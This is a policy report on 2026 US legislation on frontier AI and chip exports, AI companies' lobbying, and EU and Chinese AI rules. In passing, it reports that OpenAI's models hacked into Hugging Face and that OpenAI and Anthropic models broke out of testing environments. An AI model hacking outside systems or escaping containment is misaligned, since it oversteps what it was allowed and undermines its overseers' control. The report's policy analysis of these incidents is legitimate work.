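In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicts that Trump will sign the defence bill anyway, because he wants the military spending and money for the war with Iran. The prediction is reasonable but not certain. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law protecting social media companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him. A late White House request to change the text, which is common at this stage, is probably a greater danger to the chip bills than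 a veto.

### The frontier AI bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not deploy such a model without taking part, and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. These penalties are far heavier than those for violating the 2023 reporting duty, but the bill uses the same threshold, so it would now miss many advanced models.

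Interest rose sharply after OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. None of the three proposals had a timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

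House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bills would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

The main House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It dates from the summer of 2026, and Trahan put forward a revised version in November. Within weeks, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, put forward a draft of the SAFE AI Act.

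Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much they would require of developers:

| Bill | Main requirement or power | Status in early December 2026 |
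|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department | Introduced in September 2025; no floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Evaluations and a power to block models, without binding federal safety standards | Before the House |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release of an advanced model | Newly introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

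Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Their description fits Anthropic's experience with the export-control letter in June, although the official framework is voluntary. Under Schiff's bill, a developer would at least know that it needed approval and which agency to ask.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it would allow officials to limit the pace of development, while the other bills concentrate on finished models. This power would also be the hardest to apply, since officials would first have to agree on a measure of capability. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

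### Attempts to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate considered the bill under a procedure that needs only a simple majority but limits the contents to budget matters. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who withdrew her support within days.

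On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The opposition was weaker than that count suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Still, other members could see from the margin that preemption would be hard to pass, particularly because many of the objections came from Republican governors and attorneys general.

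Republican leaders tried again that autumn to put a preemption clause in the defence bill, but they published the final text without one. Trump then promised an executive order and wrote that "there must be only One Rulebook", MeriTalk reported in December 2025. He signed the order that week.

The issue has divided supporters of federal regulation too. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked for mandatory federal standards and independent audits. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Many AI companies want a single national standard most of all, so they have much less reason to support a bill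 that lets states set stricter rules.

### Why the chip bills moved faster

The obvious explanation is the defence bill. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been done through it. A bill attached to the defence bill does not need scarce Senate floor time or 60 votes of its own to overcome a filibuster. Members who dislike it would have to vote against military pay to stop it.

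Attaching a proposal to the defence bill does not guarantee that it becomes law. In December 2025 negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act and the ban on state AI laws from that year's bill. Such additions usually need the consent of both parties' leaders and the relevant committees, and the White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. The defence bill can also stall. Senate Democrats voted in July 2026 against opening debate on it because of the Iran war and its cost, and Roll Call reported in September that the bill would have to wait until after the elections.

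Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their frontier AI bill about three months before Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, so a head start does not explain the chip bills' progress. Public alarm also explains little of the difference, because both issues caused it in 2026. The Hugging Face attack drew attention to frontier models in the summer, and US suspicions about Megaspeed drew attention to chip exports in November, when the House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of "a developing consensus" on limiting them. But by then members already had chip bills that committees had approved and that senior senators had agreed to put in the defence bill, while they had no agreed text on frontier AI.

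Agreement on chips was easier because an existing agency, BIS, already controls their export. It has licensing officers, a control list, technical definitions and penalties, so a chip bill can change the standard for a licence in a few pages. A frontier AI bill has to establish a regulator, decide which models it covers and provide for appeals, and members can disagree about each of those choices. If Congress passed the AI Overwatch and SAFE AI Acts on the same day, the minimum ban on Blackwell sales would end after 18 months, about when most of the SAFE AI Act's measures began.

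The chip bills' foreign target also helped, because members could support them without appearing to restrain American AI developers. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Scott and the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both treated chip exports as a matter of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). American chip designers do lose sales under export bans, and technology companies lobbied hard against the bills. But members who vote for a ban can accuse its opponents of helping China, a charge that members who vote for domestic safety rules have to answer themselves.

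The dispute over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws probably did the most damage to the frontier AI bills. The chip bills avoided it because states have little say over exports. Any federal rule on developers raises it, because California and New York have already passed their own laws on developers. Republican leaders have generally wanted to limit state laws, and many Democrats and some Republicans have refused. The three recent proposals would not preempt state laws, which removes one objection but may lose them support from industry and the White House.

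Divided committee jurisdiction complicates both the chip bills and the frontier AI bills. The Armed Services committees write the defence bill, but the Senate Banking Committee is responsible for export controls, which is why Scott could have kept the chip bills out. Jurisdiction over frontier AI is split among more committees. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee both have a claim, as does the Judiciary Committee if a bill covers liability. In the Senate, Cruz's Commerce Committee would normally handle a new Commerce Department regulator, but Hawley and Blumenthal did much of their early AI work on a Judiciary subcommittee and would have the Energy Department regulate instead. Committee rivalry can delay a popular bill, but it probably mattered less here than the basic disagreement over what federal law should require.

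### What Democratic majorities may change

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its unpassed bills expire with it. The Remote Access Security Act would have to start again, despite passing the House 369 to 22. The three chip bills would also have to start again if the defence bill failed this month. They would probably be reintroduced quickly, because Warren, who supports all three, is in line to lead the Banking Committee.

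The change could matter more for frontier AI. Democratic majorities will choose which bills get hearings and floor votes, and most of the lead sponsors of the three recent proposals are Democrats. That may be why the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts appeared when they had almost no chance of passing before January. Democratic chairs could also demand the unpublished framework for testing models before release and use it to draft a law.

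They still could not pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto anything resembling the mandatory licensing that his June order rejected. A compromise might combine binding tests with limited preemption, but ARI and its allies oppose a similar trade.

Sponsors could also try to use the defence bill themselves. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the version that passed in December 2025, including one that created a Pentagon committee on future AI. Many concern the military's own use of AI, and a regulator for private developers would be a much larger addition. If Congress added the SAFE AI Act to the next defence bill and passed it in December 2027, most of the Act's measures would start in mid-2029.

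## What AI developers and chipmakers have lobbied for

Critics often accuse the leading American AI developers of supporting chip controls, which restrict their Chinese rivals, while opposing any rule that would restrict the developers themselves. The charge fits OpenAI's lobbying in 2025 well. It fits Anthropic poorly, because Anthropic asked for both kinds of rule, and it only partly fits Google and Microsoft, which complained about chip controls that hurt their cloud businesses. Nvidia opposed chip controls for years and also argued against state AI laws. Several of these positions changed in 2026, mostly towards more regulation.

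### The submissions to the 2025 Action Plan

The White House took public comments on its AI Action Plan until March 15, 2025. Meyer (2025) compared submissions from four of the largest companies for Fortune and found strong opinions on regulation and China but no shared agenda. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, looked at a wider group of commenters and found more overlap, including support for export controls and for federal preemption of state AI laws.

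OpenAI's submission, written by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025), is the best evidence for the critics. It proposed that the federal government work with developers on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis. Companies that took part would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. China and a few countries aligned with it would have no access to American AI systems.

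Lehane linked the two requests. He counted 781 state AI bills that year and argued that such laws help China because officials can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Most domestic regulation has the same enforcement gap, so his argument would apply equally to a federal safety law.

Even OpenAI did not want tighter chip controls everywhere. Lehane proposed keeping the AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers of countries but moving many more countries into the top tier and abolishing the national caps on computing power. The middle tier would have held only countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China. He recommended approaching the question through a "commercial growth lens", to win as much of the non-Chinese market as possible.

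Fortune (2025) pointed out how far OpenAI's March 2025 call for a voluntary federal arrangement was from its earlier position. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In August 2024 the company opposed a California safety bill, partly because it thought the federal government should handle frontier risks. The 2024 and 2025 positions are each defensible alone, but together they would have left no level of government with a binding rule.

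Anthropic (2025) asked for tougher chip controls than OpenAI did. In its submission of March 6, it urged the government to restrict Nvidia's H20, which officials did a month later, and to give BIS more money for enforcement. It wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. It also wanted a lower limit on orders that need no licence, because the Diffusion Rule's limit, about $40 million worth of H100s, could help smugglers.

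Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (April 2025) made a similar case to the Commerce Department. McKay reports in *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations* that the company "strongly supports" the Diffusion Rule. Anthropic also warned that Chinese buyers were stockpiling chips before the rule's May deadline. Nvidia replied that American firms should stop telling "tall tales" about smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps or among live lobsters.

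Anthropic was more cautious about domestic rules. It wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute, and it thought developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks. The government would first have to become able to gather that evidence, though Anthropic supplied some itself by reporting that its newest model had become worryingly better at parts of biological weapons work. It also supported export restrictions on some model weights, which would have applied to Anthropic but affected it little, since it doesn't publish its weights. By July it was asking for more. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for both strict export controls and transparency standards for developers.

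Google and Microsoft rent out computing power around the world, and their lobbying reflected that. Google complained that the Diffusion Rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies, and it asked for a national AI law that would override state laws. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the administration in February 2025 to lift the rule's limits on friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. Meta had not publicised its submission when Meyer wrote. Its main interest was keeping the freedom to publish model weights, as it did with its Llama models.

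There is less evidence about lobbying on the 2024 proposal to make developers report large training runs. The best-documented objection came from Omaar at the Center for Data Innovation. Large technology companies give money to the center's parent organisation, but her objection is weak evidence of what any one company wanted. She also supported some federal safety work. TechTarget reports that in 2025 she wanted the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and refocus it on standards.

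### Positions on state laws

California's SB 1047 of 2024 was the first major state bill to force AI developers to take a position on specific legal text. It would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for amendments that weakened it, mainly by limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

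SB 53, the milder law that followed, divided the companies less. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had joined a federal testing agreement or the European Union's code of practice, which would have let many of them avoid a separate Californian regime. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature was too broad. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the amended version.

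| Company | Chip controls | Federal duties on developers | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bar China; loosen the Diffusion Rule for most others (March 2025) | Licensing agency (May 2023); voluntary partnership (March 2025); agreed limits on capability (November 2026) | Against SB 1047 (August 2024); sought a way around SB 53 (August 2025); for the amended RAISE Act (December 2025) |
| Anthropic | Restrict the H20; tighten the Diffusion Rule (March and April 2025) | Compulsory testing if evidence supports it (March 2025); compulsory testing and a power to block training (November 2026) | Qualified support for SB 1047 (August 2024); for SB 53 (September 2025); for the amended RAISE Act (December 2025) |
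| Google | Diffusion Rule too hard on cloud companies (March 2025) | National law that overrides state laws (March 2025) | Against SB 1047 (2024) |
| Microsoft | Loosen the Diffusion Rule for partners (February 2025); for the GAIN AI Act (November 2025) | Licences for the most capable models (May 2023) | Its trade group TechNet opposed SB 1047 (2024) |
| Meta | Little said in public | Freedom to publish model weights (March 2025) | Against SB 1047 (2024); called SB 53 a positive step once it had passed (September 2025) |

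Only OpenAI's March 2025 row in the table matches the charge almost exactly. Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act may be the table's purest example of self-interest, because the act would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones and Microsoft is one of the largest American buyers.

### Nvidia

Nvidia sells chips, so it had reason to oppose restrictions on its customers wherever they were. In January 2025 it called the Diffusion Rule "misguided". Later that year it fought the GAIN AI Act, dismissing the thinking behind such rules as "doomer science fiction", in a phrase quoted by Gizmodo. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that chips were scarce and that American researchers could not use the advanced chips sold abroad. Nvidia denied that its foreign sales left American customers short.

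Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and then Republican senators in Washington on December 3, 2025, according to Brown (2025) in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. During the visit he criticised both state AI laws and chip limits, TechRadar reported in *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. "We should offer the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market," he told reporters that month, as later quoted by The Next Web. Within days, negotiators had left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill and Trump had agreed to H200 sales. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the act's omission a major win for the company.

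In 2026 Nvidia's public and private positions differed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is the only source for this, he had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia later imposed its own tracking software on some customers, which makes his account easier to believe.

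At the end of September, Nvidia and AMD were still asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia's position became much weaker in November, when news reports described a relationship between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive and alleged that she had worked for Chinese intelligence. Huang later testified that he had not believed this and had never given her confidential information. Lawmakers and campaigners said the allegations made new chip laws more likely, according to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (The Straits Times, 2026).

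CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports that Nvidia restricted its own foreign sales in the week of Huang's December 3 Senate hearing. There, Senator Banks complained that Nvidia had paid dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment, Faisal reports. He also acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which the company had once treated as a joke.

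It is unclear how far Nvidia now supports new controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) endorsed none of the three chip bills. He wrote that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country, which is close to the idea behind the GAIN AI Act. But he also wanted the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology, and he promised to comply with whatever the government decided.

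Nvidia would give up less by supporting the AI Overwatch Act than it would have a year earlier. BIS already presumes it will refuse licences for the Blackwell chips that the Act would ban, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Because Nvidia isn't making the sales in question, endorsing the ban during a scandal would be weak evidence that it had changed its mind.

### Lobbying and election money

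Senator Banks put Nvidia's spending against the GAIN AI Act at $5 million. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes a larger effort, costing nearly $10.5 million, to preserve the industry's sales to China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run it, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. The two figures may overlap. Even the larger one is small next to the sales at stake, since Nvidia's licensed sales to China brought in that much about every ten hours in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

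The model developers spent less on lobbying but were catching up. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $720,000 to slightly more than OpenAI's 2025 total. Meta spent over $24 million in 2024 across all the issues it lobbies on.

Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta had committed about $65 million to its own committees by February 2026, mostly for state races.

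That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. The group wants transparency rules for developers, which would bind Anthropic too, and supports chip export controls on China. It opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. Donations by OpenAI's president, Brockman, undercut the company's later support for the RAISE Act, although OpenAI does not control how he spends his own money.

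### The shift in 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week or so after OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI. Some signatories held shares that would probably lose value if progress slowed. But they signed as individuals, and the letter did not necessarily change what their employers lobbied for.

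The companies' leaders followed in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Hsiao (2026) explains in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that the developers wanted a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight, which they said they could not arrange alone. A company that slows down by itself loses customers to those that don't, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law.

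Huang suggested that the alarm over AI hacking also served as marketing, since a model dangerous enough to frighten governments must be very capable. He has his own commercial interest, because developers who train less buy fewer chips.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic was already writing legislation. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates disliked it. They called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, on three grounds:

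- The outside evaluators who checked a developer's models would not have needed a licence.
- The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The bill would have overridden some state laws.

The second of these would have made the blocking power very hard to use, because catastrophic risks from AI are mostly uncertain and distant. By the time officials could prove that one was imminent, the developer might already have released the model or lost control of it. The third was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its $20 million donation. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

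#### The proposals of November 2026

Amodei set out a tougher plan on November 30 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted the law to require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. It would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

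The waiting period would restrain the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models to use. It would also roughly preserve their lead over American rivals, who would face the same wait. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Anthropic paired the plan with a delay to its own next training run.

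Altman and Brockman made a different proposal the same day. Leading developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of it. It is striking that Brockman co-wrote this proposal, given his donations to Leading the Future.

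The limits need a unit of measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Four days later, Kaplan, of Anthropic, replied with an offer to work with OpenAI and published Anthropic's own figures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, since developers could keep the score steady while improving their models through reinforcement learning. The three Claude models had nearly identical prediction errors but rising capability scores, which suggests he is right.

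OpenAI had changed its position considerably since March 2025, when it wanted nothing compulsory. But it was now proposing an agreement among companies, while Amodei was proposing a law. An agreement might take effect sooner, but a company could leave it as soon as it became inconvenient.

### Self-interest and belief

A cynic can explain most of this record by commercial interest, without assuming that anyone fears a catastrophe. A chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China may end up in a data centre that OpenAI or Anthropic rents. Export controls also hold back Chinese competitors that offer similar models at lower prices. Cloud companies want to keep partner countries open because they sell there, and Nvidia wanted every market open.

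Companies' positions on open-weight models also follow their business models. In July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models while Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do sell such access, had not signed.

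Domestic rules can also help established companies, because a developer worth a trillion dollars can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. This argument is weaker for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which exempt smaller companies from their heavier duties and so give small rivals an advantage, at least until they grow.

The companies' defenders reply that one belief about risk can support both kinds of rule. Anthropic reported in its 2025 submission that R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, answered most of its test questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking had an obviously malicious purpose. Someone who takes that result seriously will want developers with poor safeguards to have fewer chips and the government to test every powerful model, including American ones. Clark (2025) told a House committee that DeepSeek had probably bought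 the H800s used for R1 before the October 2023 controls took effect.

This reply is reasonable for a company that asks for both rules, but it does not justify much of OpenAI's submission of the same month, in which Lehane described Chinese models as a danger while wanting only voluntary testing in the United States. He could have believed that American developers were careful enough without a law. OpenAI's security failures in 2026 make that belief harder to hold, and may be why the company changed its position.

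A company shows its beliefs more reliably by what it is prepared to give up than by what it says about danger. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. Endorsing SB 53 also required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework much like the one the law requires.

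Some of its other choices could hurt its business more. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, and an executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its recommendation of a 10^25 threshold would bring more of its models under regulation. A government power to block training could one day stop its most valuable project.

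In 2027, members of Congress will be better able to tell which AI developers want binding rules even without federal preemption. The three recent frontier AI proposals would not override stronger state laws, so developers that want such rules will be able to publicly support a specific bill.

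## How the European Union, China and the United Kingdom divide domestic and outward controls

The United States controls chip exports by law but tests advanced models mostly by agreement. The United Kingdom's approach is fairly similar. The European Union and China also restrict some exports, but they impose binding duties on AI developers at home as well.

### The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

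The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based (Article 2). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore have to follow the Act if they want European customers.

The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, for example if they make biological weapons easier to develop. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out that the Act presumes a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained at that scale by June 2025.

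Under the Act, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is equally capable. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act, and Article 51 mentions better algorithms as a reason to do so. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in late July 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The drafters expected most notices to come early because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, large training runs take considerable planning and developers have to set aside the computing power in advance.

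The Californian company in the earlier example, with $2 billion in annual revenue and a planned training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, does not have to notify any American agency of the run. But if it intends to sell the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission, usually before training begins.

*Article 55* lists what the company must do next:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
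- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

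### What the Commission can enforce

The duties on these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it (European Commission's *Article 92*). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also "request" that a company reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model or recall it, and it can fine a company that refuses. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the Californian company, the maximum would be about $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's own law.

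A company does not need the EU's approval to begin a training run or release a model, and a recall would remove the model only from the European market.

The Commission has started cautiously. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when discussion is not enough. Its model-evaluation unit is also small, with 36 people according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

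In an open letter to EU leaders that autumn, three research and advocacy groups pointed out a deeper weakness, which is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computing power they used. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Outside estimates cannot replace such checks, as Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models showed.

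#### The research exemption

The first hard case concerns the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. According to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), it is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

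Both companies' models broke out of testing environments, and it is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers such escapes, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains.

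The Commission's best argument is probably the wording of Article 55, which requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale. This argument is fairly strong for a model already on sale or close to release, but much weaker for a prototype the company never meant to sell. If the exemption prevails, a developer could use its most powerful model internally for months without any European duty, even though California already requires regular risk summaries at that stage.

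#### The 2026 amendments

The EU loosened the AI Act in 2026, but mostly for ordinary business uses of AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a July regulation that postponed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, from August 2026 to December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. The regulation did not postpone the duties on the most powerful models, those with systemic risk. It also let the AI Office carry out on-site inspections of companies whose AI systems run on their own models. Frontier developers still benefit from an older concession that gives models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

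### European export controls

The EU keeps a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but national governments decide whether to license each export. In 2025 the Commission added some chipmaking tools and advanced computing components that international export-control groups had failed to agree on. The EU has adopted nothing like the American presumption of denial for AI chips, and such a rule would block few exports because hardly any leading AI chips are European.

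Chipmaking machines are the exception, because ASML is Dutch. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for the best machines of the previous generation, and it extended the requirement to two older models a year later and to some inspection equipment in April 2025. The rules don't name China. The Dutch government said in 2023 that it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, avoid strategic dependence on other countries and preserve Dutch technological leadership.

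These controls are weak evidence of what Europeans would have chosen on their own, because American officials had pressed the Dutch government for years. The MATCH Act would increase that pressure.

EU law also pushes the bloc in a different direction from the United States. The AI Act relies mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and it excludes military and national security uses because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. The Commission is therefore much better placed to regulate products sold in Europe than to run a security policy against a rival, while the reverse is largely true of an American president.

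### What Chinese regulators inspect

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment for any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company must also register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, and in practice needs the regulator's acceptance before a public launch. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

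The assessment mostly concerns a model's outputs. Under the technical standard of February 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 percent of them. The list of risks begins with threats to "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the state, and also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial violations.

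China's assessment requirement does not depend on how much computing power went into training. A small chatbot open to the public needs an assessment, while a very large model that a company uses only for its own research does not. The Chinese system is stricter than the American one before release, but a model could meet every political requirement and still be able to find and exploit software flaws, and the regulator would learn of that ability only if someone tested for it.

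Chinese officials have said they want broader rules. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), the legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. A law on computing power might set a reporting threshold, but it might equally deal with building and sharing data centres. Officials gave no date for the legislation, and the government first put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023.

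China already controls compute at home in another way, by restricting the use of foreign chips. Its officials decide how many H200s companies may import, and in November 2025 Reuters reported that they had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. These measures interfere more directly with developers' choice of hardware than anything Washington imposes on American companies. But their purpose is to reduce dependence on American suppliers, and developers can use as many Chinese chips as they can get.

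### China's outward controls

China's strongest position in the chip supply chain is in rare earths, metals needed for chipmaking machines and many other products. In October 2025 it announced controls that also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology. Mayer Brown (2025) compared them to the American foreign direct product rule, but noted that they covered many commercial goods whether or not they had a security use. The commerce ministry also signalled that it would more closely review exports connected to advanced chips and to AI with potential military applications. China suspended the controls the following month under its trade truce with the United States, though Pillsbury advised companies to prepare for their possible return in 2026.

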